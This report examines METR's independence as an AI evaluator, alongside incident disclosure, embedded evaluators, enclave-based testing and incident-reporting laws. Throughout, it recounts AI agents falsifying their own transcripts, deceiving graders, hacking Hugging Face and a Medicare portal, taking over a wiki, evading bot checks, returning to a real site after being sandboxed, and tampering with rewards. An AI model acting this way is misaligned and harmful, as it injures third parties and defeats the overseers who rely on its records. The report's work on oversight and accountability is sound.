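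Gyges also noted that Holden Karnofsky, a former chief executive of Coefficient Giving whom METR thanked in some of its early work, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges added that several prominent METR employees used to hold prominent roles at Coefficient Giving. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff.

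METR responded to the point about Christiano by saying that he joined the board after the investigation ended. This answers any suggestion that the investigator had a spouse on the board while writing the report. But OpenAI appointed him only about two weeks after METR published, so they may already have been discussing the seat during the investigation. The response also doesn't address METR's next investigation of OpenAI, in which the same investigator would have an obvious conflict of interest.

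AI companies and safety officials gave Curi a more general defense. They said that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading companies are well suited to evaluating what models can do. That is true, and METR would probably have few qualified people left if it turned away everyone with a friend or former employer in the industry. But this only explains why the ties exist; it doesn't make them harmless. A small field can still keep people off cases involving their spouses, close friends or recent employers, particularly if several organizations share the work.

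METR's conflict-of-interest policy is a partial safeguard. METR summarizes it as a commitment to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges wanted METR to meet the stricter standard that applies to accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and similar history between the two firms' managers would also be a concern. Gyges thought this standard would probably require METR to stop evaluating Anthropic altogether.

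Gyges also proposed that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. That seems sensible, and it would cost METR little compared with its new funding. METR would be accepting the kind of outside judgment it asks AI companies to accept on matters in which they have a stake.

None of this shows that a friendship changed a finding. The August report described OpenAI's agents less favorably than OpenAI had, which is some evidence against favoritism toward OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, the company involved in most of the ties Gyges described.

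### Control over the text and the threat of losing access

METR's editorial independence depends on the terms it negotiates each time. These have ranged from giving companies no editorial control over its spring report to giving Anthropic a veto over its October review. METR even shared the disclosure of its own security incidents with several AI companies before publication, and made minor wording changes in response to their feedback. Sharing that post was reasonable, since the incidents involved access the companies had granted, but it shows how routine such consultation has become.

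METR's weakest point is that it may lose access if it displeases a company. Torchbearer Community's *Evaluating AI Capabilities* notes that outside evaluators depend on AI companies for access, timing and the terms of their confidentiality agreements. A company can benefit from this dependence without threatening anyone. METR had already acknowledged in August that its need for good relationships affected some of its judgment calls.

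Some evidence points the other way. According to METR's *Updates*, a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and in March reported several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with similar results. Neither company stopped working with METR. However, a company can fix a weakness in its monitoring system and may be glad to hear about it. It is unknown whether a company would be as patient with a finding that delayed a major product or exposed it to a lawsuit.

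METR also has some bargaining power because it works with several competing AI developers. If one of them expelled it after a critical report, the others' continued cooperation would make that developer's decision look bad. This works only if the public learns of the expulsion and the reason for it, and a confidentiality agreement could prevent METR from giving the reason.

### Gyges's argument against relying on METR at Anthropic

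Gyges was responding to a particular comparison. Amodei had written that embedded evaluators have a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees. Gyges rejected the comparison on three grounds:

1. METR is too close to Anthropic, both socially and financially, to be independent of it.
2. METR has too few people to monitor a company with thousands of employees and millions of users.
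3. METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke.

Gyges concluded that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, and called the first ground the most serious and the third the least. The order should arguably be reversed, because METR can assign different people, publish its grants and hire more staff, but it cannot give itself legal power over Anthropic. Even if METR had ample money and staff and no friends at Anthropic, it would still be there only with the company's permission, whereas a bank cannot ask its supervisor to leave.

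How much this matters depends on whether a check must be able to stop a company, which METR cannot do, or only expose conduct that the company would prefer to hide, which METR has already done with some success. Its August investigation could not compel OpenAI to do anything, but it established that agents had put false entries in their own transcripts, which OpenAI's report had played down. Outsiders who can act, such as lawmakers, customers and insurers, need information of this kind.

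Torchbearer Community replies that even a perfectly trustworthy warning matters only if someone is required to act on it. It adds that outside testing can shift the burden of proof to critics, who then have to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* similarly argues that companies should not pursue research that risks killing everyone unless they can first prove that it is safe. This is an objection to letting evaluation substitute for law, and it would apply equally to any other voluntary evaluator. METR had itself disclaimed the role of overseer in 2024.

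Gyges also argued that societies mostly let an industry police itself when government rules would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. None of those industries, Gyges added, regularly describes its products as a threat to national security or human survival, the way Amodei describes AI. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that he welcomed the companies' transparency but thought it insufficient because it rests only on their goodwill.

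The essay is least convincing on Amodei's motives. Gyges called the comparison with bank supervisors a malicious lie intended to sabotage regulation and considered METR complicit for not correcting it. The essay gives good reasons to think the comparison is misleading but no direct evidence of that intent. Gyges also acknowledged at the start that Anthropic might simply have formulated or communicated the policy badly.

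The milder doubts lasted longer. Later in September, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discussed how to make the access that companies had promised produce useful results. In October, Aswad (2026) was still asking in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

### Too few people

METR largely agrees with its critics about staffing. It had about 35 employees in the summer of 2026 and was offering salaries of up to $503,000, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. Barnes said that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money to grow, but that too few people were qualified. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help, and she said there was far more work than her staff could cover.

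The figures support her claim about money. Even at the top advertised salary, $71 million would pay about 140 people for a year, before benefits, computing and other costs. METR also says its base salaries are competitive with those of the top AI companies. But a nonprofit cannot offer shares, and those companies are competing for the same researchers.

Gyges joked that METR might not have enough relevant staff for a poker game. That is an exaggeration, since METR's website lists 27 technical staff, though many presumably work on things other than evaluating Anthropic. The comparison with Anthropic's thousands of employees is also a little unfair, because no auditor examines everything. In August, three people and a large number of AI analysts went through about 1,300 transcripts. But that investigation covered a single incident, relied heavily on analysis that nobody had time to verify,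 and involved some of METR's most experienced people. METR could not do the same at several companies at once, let alone all year.

Hiring also conflicts with the demand for personal independence. People who already know how a leading company trains and monitors its models could be useful at METR soonest, but most of them learned this by working at one. Each such hire makes METR more capable but also gives critics another example of its staff's personal ties to the companies. Training newcomers would avoid this problem, but it takes longer, and the incidents of 2026 needed prompt investigation.

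### METR's own security

An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing companies is an attractive target, and the two security incidents METR disclosed on August 31 show some of the difficulty of staying secure. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud machine. The researcher had used AI to write an app for managing the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login requirement. An attacker found the site and asked an agent for its access key.

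The theft lasted three weeks partly because METR was using free credits, so no bill arrived to alert anyone. The key also had no spending limit, and large bursts of activity were normal during METR's tests. Besides creating dependence, the free credits had removed an ordinary safeguard.

In May, METR received a tip that it was being targeted by hackers, who were apparently looking for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. They used AI agents to search for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up credentials. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to read an unpublished database. The database was supposed to contain only material from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive output from other models.

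METR took the viewer offline when the attack began, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it. The attackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public websites from its internal systems and added monitoring. It deserves credit for publishing a detailed and embarrassing account. But these were fairly basic mistakes for an organization whose access depends on keeping secrets. A company deciding whether to give METR training data would be right to ask about them. A single break-in at METR could also do more harm as more companies rely on it.

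### Other nonprofits

Apollo Research is probably the nearest alternative for investigating root causes. In July it proposed that outsiders examine a model's training as well as the finished product. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes the proposal's three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints. At the next, it also reads the training data, the reward systems and the records of the model's attempts. The highest level covers the developer's decisions, including what staff saw when warning signs appeared and how they responded. Those are largely the subjects that OpenAI had kept out of METR's August investigation.

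Apollo has already done the simplest kind of this work. It took intermediate checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, trained them further, and tested them. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 87% of the time, up from 40% for an earlier one. METR is therefore not the only outside group that can study how training changes a model's behavior.

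Apollo Research has also published its own policies, in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), but it needs the companies' consent just as METR does. Redwood Research is less separate from METR than its role in August suggests, because METR's website now lists Ryan Greenblatt among its technical staff. More nonprofits from the same circle would give companies and the public a second opinion, but would not satisfy people who object to the circle itself.

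### Contractors and competitors

Commercial firms could supply more people. Booz Allen, a large technology and defense contractor, already evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations measure only performance and omit important matters such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software or how much its answers vary. His criticism is fair, but checking a product for a customer is different from working out why hundreds of agents conspired to deceive a grader. A contractor would need to acquire expertise in such investigations, perhaps from the same small group of researchers.

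A firm that depends on fees from the company it examines also has a reason to be lenient. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that companies now either produce their own safety evaluations or choose the vendors who do, and proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggested a shared industry fund, or a rule under which companies "can pay but not select" their auditors. Either would make a firm less financially dependent on the company and less afraid of losing the next contract, but the company would still have to grant it access.

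Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Competitors have the skills and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have a reason to exaggerate them, and a proper investigation would give them access to their rival's most valuable secrets. Curi reported that some people considered the idea unlikely because the competition is so fierce. A former adviser to President Trump proposed bringing in the well-known programmer John Carmack. People who distrust METR may well trust Carmack, but adding one programmer would not solve the shortage of staff.

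### A test that Google could not see

Brundage now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded in January 2026. In August AVERI reported on a pilot that reduces how much a company and an evaluator have to trust each other. Normally, an evaluator who tests a model through the company's service reveals the test questions to the company, which could later train on them. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model itself, but companies almost never give outsiders a copy.

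AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The procedure, as MINT Research explains it, went roughly like this:

1. Each side submitted the code it wanted to run, and the other side had to approve it. Either could hide parts that contained trade secrets, but the hidden parts were supposed to call only functions from an agreed list, none of which could send data out.
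2. The hardware produced a signed statement that the enclave was running the approved code.
3. Google's model and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
4. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers, then gave Google a confidential report.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, with questions from an unused part of AILuminate, a set of safety tests. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions. The pilot's technical report estimated, from measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia, that the encryption slows computation by less than 5%. Legal agreements and code review were a greater burden.

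The pilot was more ambitious than a 2024 demonstration that had used the much older GPT-2 as a stand-in, but it fell short of its own design. AVERI accepted that some of Google's code remained uninspected. It also still had to trust Google partly, because Google's own services signed and verified the statement about what the enclave was running. The model fit on a single chip, whereas the largest models need many. The pilot showed the public that the method works, but nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn how the model performed.

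This technique would not have explained the attack on Hugging Face. It protects questions and models, while METR needed to read transcripts and ask people what they had been thinking. A later version might let investigators search training data without being able to copy it, which would address one of the companies' main objections to root-cause work. It could also weaken METR's near-monopoly, because a company can more easily admit an evaluator it does not know well if the hardware keeps the company's secrets safe.

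AVERI avoids some but not all of METR's financial problems. It took no payment for the pilot and refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, but like METR, it accepts free credits from several of those companies, including Google DeepMind.

### What stronger assurance would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework from AVERI that helps show how far METR's work is from a full audit. It defines an audit of an AI developer as rigorous outside verification of the developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Its four AI Assurance Levels range from AAL-1, an audit of a system within a limited period, to AAL-4, continuous verification that holds up even against deception.

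METR did not call its August investigation an audit, but the comparison is useful:

| Requirement | METR's August investigation |
|---|---|
| Deep access to non-public information | Strong for one week of transcripts, but none to training data |
| Verification of the company's claims | Partial: METR checked claims about the agents' behavior but not about their training |
| Evaluation of practices against standards | None, because safeguards and OpenAI's response were out of scope |
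| Continuous verification (AAL-4) | Six days on site, after the event |
| Resistance to deception (AAL-4) | Partial: METR tested for missing transcripts but relied on AI analysts that sometimes took the agents' side |

By this measure, the investigation lasted about as long as one at the lowest level and covered less than a full audit would. This is partly because METR has a small staff, but mostly because of the terms OpenAI agreed to. Brundage and colleagues found that even the best outside assessments of AI lacked features standard in more established industries, so METR's competitors would not have done much better on the same terms.

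Even honest evaluators would need records that the company cannot quietly select from if they are to resist deception, such as logs that an outside party stores as the agents produce them. METR did a simple version of this when it checked its transcripts against the message board. Evaluators would also have to guard against deception by the models, since some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their own transcripts.

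Continuous verification would keep a company from choosing which period outsiders may study. But it would put the same evaluators among the same engineers for months or years, and some of them would become friends. To do this work well, an organization would have to rotate its evaluators between companies, which takes a much larger staff than METR has.

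## Incident reporting and outside access from September to December 2026

AI companies adopted incident reporting more readily than outside investigation. By mid-October, OpenAI was publishing cases of misbehavior by its agents, and Anthropic was monitoring its riskier tests in real time. Anthropic also agreed to an investigation by METR and gave METR employees space in its offices. But in early December, METR's website still had no independent finding about which aspects of a model's training had caused an incident.

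### OpenAI's promise to report incidents

OpenAI promised a reporting standard after outside researchers revealed that its agents had written to external websites. On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not told the public about the incident.

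OpenAI wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing misalignment incidents and that a framework would follow within weeks, Gizmodo reported. It distinguished these incidents from its models' misalignment properties, which it already shared. A company can publish careful statistics on how often a model cheats in tests without disclosing an incident in which its agents take over someone else's website.

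OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which dates from May, already has a section on detecting and investigating critical safety incidents and reporting them to outsiders. The wiki incident shows that a procedure for critical incidents does not guarantee that the public will hear about a strange incident.

The hardest part of any such standard is deciding which incidents trigger it. The wiki incident would clearly qualify based on the agents' conduct, but hardly based on damage, because almost nobody was using the site. Conduct is the better trigger for learning about root causes. The notes that OpenAI's agents left for one another in May also did little harm, but they were an early sign of the coordination behind the July attack.

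To judge an incident's cause, outsiders would need at least the records that Ezell and colleagues had wanted in every incident report. They would also need access before the company settles on its own explanation, because a company that announces only finished cases has already chosen which ones to investigate more deeply.

By October 16, according to Fortune, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. This was a considerable change from six weeks earlier, when the company had been silent about the wiki. However, the public heard about most of these cases months after they happened. Readers also can't tell from the total how often OpenAI's agents misbehave without knowing how many runs the company searched and how it chose the cases to publish.

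### The Medicare breach

A breach in Australia is a harder test of voluntary disclosure because it affected a government. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system, but the government did not learn of it until September. According to the Australian publication Information Age, the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

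A reporting deadline would help a great deal if a company discovers a breach promptly but waits to tell anyone. It would not help much if the company discovers the breach late, as OpenAI did with Hugging Face, because the failure is then in its monitoring. Whatever the cause of the delay, the Australian government could not check its records, close the weakness or decide whether to warn people until it knew something had happened.

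OpenAI had acted faster in July, but Hugging Face had already announced the attack by then, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. A victim that has not noticed an attack cannot apply that pressure and depends most on the company's goodwill.

The breach is also a reason not to make reporting depend on the amount of damage. A company might reasonably rate an intrusion with minor effects as a minor incident, but the owner of a health insurance system will want to know about any intrusion. The company should tell the owner of the affected system first, even if it needs longer to prepare a public account.

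### Incidents that outsiders found

AI agents that end up on the open web leave traces that outside researchers can find without a company's permission. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for studying AI behavior, began publishing such cases in September. Its *Incident Investigations* lists five cases between September 23 and October 14, three of them on a blog written by volunteers.

The first report concerned early rogue activity and attempted hacking on urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses. A week later, Transluce described similar incidents in which agents appeared to have used aggressive techniques to get public data from US and Canadian government websites. In another case, agents were answering a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. One agent workflow spread its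 code across 42 web addresses to analyze the recording.

These cases extend beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Transluce found that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models had tried to get past websites' bot checks while working on public benchmarks, but it did not establish that any succeeded. It could not identify the model or the operator in the Garner case or in a case involving searches of old newspapers. As with Hugging Face in July, someone else holds the transcripts that contain the explanation.

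That problem disappears when the tester and the affected party both come forward. In October, the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for benchmark answers, which did not exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), the agents probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title, though nobody was harmed.

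Trajectory Labs then redirected the agents to a local copy of the website. The agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and went back to it twice. Unlike Mythos 5, which had persuaded itself that real systems were fake, these agents knew which site was real, so confusion about the setting can't explain their return. The instruction never to give up might explain it. An impossible task had also pushed OpenAI's agents toward cheating in July.

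The two organizations published their accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it actively, and report fully afterward.

Neely argues that each side published candidly because it knew the other would publish too, and that such reports will initially do more than legislation to set standards. The example is a good one, but it depends on the affected party noticing the attack and knowing whose agents were responsible, as Epoch AI did. The first two organizations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing, so they could not have published reports that pressed Anthropic to be candid.

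Evaluators also run agents and are just as capable of losing track of them. By the end of August, METR had begun checking its own evaluations and reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties (METR, 2026).

### Anthropic's searches and its rules for testers

A routine search of every run is the closest thing inside a company to METR's proposed log. Anthropic announced on August 31 that it had run automated monitors over transcripts from recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox software, it found no model that had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find sandbox misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none of this compromised an outside system. Near misses like these belong in a log because they show where the next incident could start.

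Anthropic also built a classifier that watches its cybersecurity tests as they run. If a model aggressively probes its sandbox or unexpectedly gets onto the internet, the classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The company asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules, including these:

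- Run cyber tests without internet access by default, and verify this before every test.
- Have the model try to escape the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection.
- Confirm that each challenge can be solved.
- Phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the setting ("You do not have internet access").
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity throughout, and stop any run that leaves its scope.

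The rule about instructions is consistent with Anthropic's later reruns of Claude Opus 4.7, in which a plain prohibition stopped the misbehavior. Mythos 5 occasionally ignored such a prohibition in AISI's reruns, so the monitoring also has to work.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic's incidents

On September 9, Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its incidents for eight weeks, with an option to extend. Nine days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own inquiry had yet to determine how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet, whether they had knowingly disregarded the signs, and whether motivated reasoning explained why several of them had failed to stop.

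Anthropic's September assessment partly answered these questions. The company already had the reruns and measurements of internal activity, so METR could contribute most by checking that analysis and investigating how the behavior arose in training. Anthropic had not found a definitive root cause there.

The inquiry was useful before it began, because Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering material for METR. A company that has to hand over its records may review some that it would otherwise not have examined.

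The eight weeks, counted from September 9, ended on November 4. On December 5, METR's home page featured its August report on OpenAI but nothing from the inquiry into Anthropic's incidents. This doesn't mean that Anthropic was holding up a report, since the parties may have extended the work and METR was busy. Between September 22 and November 5, METR published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report and an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Three months after the agreement, the public knew the causes of the incidents mainly from Anthropic's own analysis.

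### Evaluators inside the company

An investigator who arrives after an incident first has to find out which records exist. METR needed three visits to get nearly complete transcripts from OpenAI. One advantage of the permanent team that Dario Amodei proposed in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* is that it could open them on the first day.

In the passage that Gyges quotes, Amodei called on each leading AI company to give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei considered this the key to verifying any promise to slow down AI development, and he committed Anthropic to it without waiting for its competitors.

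The inclusion of training addresses Apollo Research's objection that testing a finished model comes too late. If a bad habit forms early in training, a test before release can at most detect it, and only if the test happens to provoke it. By then the company has paid for the training and may have used the model internally for weeks.

Anthropic's own account further supports Apollo's argument. In February, the company threw away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also discovered that it had accidentally trained on the chain of thought in a fraction of runs, which could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April, it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as being broken or letting a model earn rewards by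 cheating. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

An outsider who tested only the released model would have seen none of this, but one with access during training could have seen it and might have questioned the dismissed warnings while the problems were still easy to correct. Anthropic also trained a model on 80 real tasks with exploitable flaws, and in simulations the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own rewards. This is weaker evidence about the summer's incidents, because the experiment concentrated flaws that ordinary training would have mixed with much sound material.

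### Capture

The main objection to embedding evaluators in a company is that, after months of working alongside its engineers, they may come to share its view of what is normal. This applies even to evaluators with no money at stake, but the objection is stronger when money is involved. On September 18, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

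In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Stanciuc (2026) pointed out that Anthropic would pay Accenture, though Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting the problem, but Accenture would still have an incentive to be lenient.

On the same day, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organizations signed an open letter on what embedding would require. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Miles Brundage of AVERI and a member of METR's policy staff. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions and names significant incidents of real-world harm among the things evaluators should assess.

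Anthropic gave more details of its plans on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had begun to give a METR team access similar to what employees have, and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, was also working with Anthropic as an evaluator. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organizations, including Hugging Face.

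The METR team had six members, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It could not veto publication of their conclusions, as Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasized. The arrangements meet some of the letter's conditions better than others:

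| Condition in the open letter | Anthropic's arrangements |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and take no payment that depends on their findings | METR can publish without a veto. Anthropic pays Accenture, which also helps businesses adopt AI |
| Several organizations take part, with different expertise | METR, SecureBio and Accenture, with others under discussion |
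| Evaluators publish findings and evidence, subject to brief and narrow redaction | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Anthropic acknowledged that no settled funding system existed |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Access for METR is "employee-like" |

Under the letter's terms, a company may pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result and the two have no other significant business together. Whether Accenture meets the second condition depends on how much of its client work involves Claude. The last row is also open to interpretation, because employees differ greatly in what they may see. A junior engineer's access would not be enough to trace a behavior through a model's training. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, added that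 access has to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

The letter's condition about retaliation is the hardest to meet while access is voluntary. In September, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. The decision caused concern at AISI, which had worked with the company before. About five weeks earlier, AISI had disclosed the unsanctioned actions that Anthropic's models took in its tests. There is no evidence that the disclosure led to the refusal, but an evaluator that depends on permission can't easily rule out a connection.

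### Confidentiality

Anthropic said that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows this information to embedded evaluators, who share evidence and conclusions.

The METR team works on Anthropic's equipment, which reduces the risk that someone will steal this information from METR's own systems.

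Deeper access also gives a company more to redact, and this problem is harder to solve. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who had seen only the company's own report. METR had much better access for its next major assessment, which Anthropic redacted extensively.

### METR's October proposal and its price

An investigation prompted by an incident is usually limited to the scope of that incident. In August, METR could study only the models and dates that OpenAI had chosen, which left open whether the behavior was part of a broader pattern. On October 14, METR proposed alignment assessments that would not require an incident. Assessors can look for a model's tendencies in many settings, including some where no one has reported a problem, and might find a dangerous tendency before it causes damage. Investigating an incident still has an advantage, because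 the behavior occurred without an artificial test that might have provoked it.

METR estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry at OpenAI would have used more than $10 million in API credits, which pay for use of a company's models. That is at least 25 times the roughly $400,000 in credits used during the six days in August. At the August average of about $300 per transcript, $10 million would pay for the analysis of about 33,000 transcripts. This would have covered a large share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, whereas METR received only about 1,300 transcripts. In practice, investigators would also spend some of the money on reruns and on having a second model check the first.

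The estimate shows how much the August investigation had to leave out, and it makes the argument over free credits more serious. One such inquiry would use about 14% of the $71 million that METR announced in August. If METR accepts credits from the company instead, it depends on that company to donate them as well as to permit the inquiry.

### Evidence that Anthropic removed

On November 5, METR published two documents about the use of AI to speed up AI research at Anthropic. When a company's models improve faster, it has less time to find out why the last one misbehaved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. In the other document, a review of the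 corresponding section of Anthropic's August risk report, METR said the company had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company told METR that it did not want confidential information to accelerate other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions were made and whether its findings depended on them. It disclosed both, and included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

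The loss is greater because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Outside scientists could have helped most with this kind of evidence, but they can only accept METR's judgment or ignore it.

Ajeya Cotra, who had taken part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, had warned against this situation in September. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to speak of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because most are too vague to confirm or refute. NPR's Huo (2026) also reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

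Cotra wants investigators to produce concrete evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that outsiders have to trust METR not to lie but don't have to trust that it made every difficult scientific judgment correctly. Publication would also let readers tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She conceded that no investigation can be perfectly open, and that METR had not published the prompts or code behind its August report.

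By that standard, the August report on OpenAI's agents did well and the November assessment did poorly. It is hard to blame METR for the difference, because the two investigations dealt with different kinds of evidence. Details of how a company accelerates its research are more useful to a competitor than a description of agents breaking into Hugging Face.

METR's criticism of the August risk report does not prove that Anthropic was dishonest. A company can understate a rapid change because its figures are out of date or because the evidence is ambiguous, and METR did find the evidence ambiguous. The report also contained plenty of unflattering material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi was glad that Anthropic had voluntarily revealed so much, some of it alarming, but added the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

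Outside review makes that condition easier to check. In an earlier example, from May, METR (2026) published both its original review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and an updated review that anticipated changes Anthropic was expected to make to the public version. METR recommended the original to readers because it covered the report as METR had first received it. Readers could compare the two reviews and see what had changed, which a single, final review would not have shown.

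Voluntary access has therefore revealed more than companies disclosed on their own. Without access from Anthropic, no outsider could have said with authority that its August report understated the acceleration. But companies have been most candid about failures that are over, such as a broken sandbox or a reckless agent, and least candid about how they build their models.

Root-cause investigations face a particular difficulty in publishing evidence because competitors could learn from it. Cotra's first argument for publication is that AI companies, which rarely share details of their methods in private, would learn enough to copy what works. Anthropic removed evidence because other developers might learn from it. A finding that traces misbehavior to a particular part of training could help competitors avoid the same mistake, but it might also show them how to train a more capable model.

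## Public funding and legal powers to investigate

METR saw only what OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to show it. A government can demand records that a company does not want to share. California, New York and the European Union had all passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents before the attack on Hugging Face. Those laws mostly ensure that officials hear about an incident, and do much less to establish why it happened.

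### Reporting duties in California, New York and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority.

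Most of the incidents the act lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, none of which the July attack caused. The listed incident closest to the attack is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents did try to deceive a scorer they believed was reading their transcripts, but lawyers could argue at length over whether a scorer counts as a control and whether the risk of catastrophe had risen.

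The Office of Emergency Services receives the reports, but the act gives it no power to read transcripts, question staff or order an ablation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the incidents, so it will not show the public what caused any particular incident.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has a shorter deadline of 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposed no duty on OpenAI in July.

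The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation. Companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, calls for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, and for a root cause analysis that covers what led the model to its harmful output and which safeguards failed. The company writes this analysis itself, but the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help.

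Those enforcement powers began on August 2, twelve days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack. They may also not cover all of a case like this one, because the act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI sold a version of GPT-5.6 Sol to the public, but an unreleased prototype carried out most of the attack.

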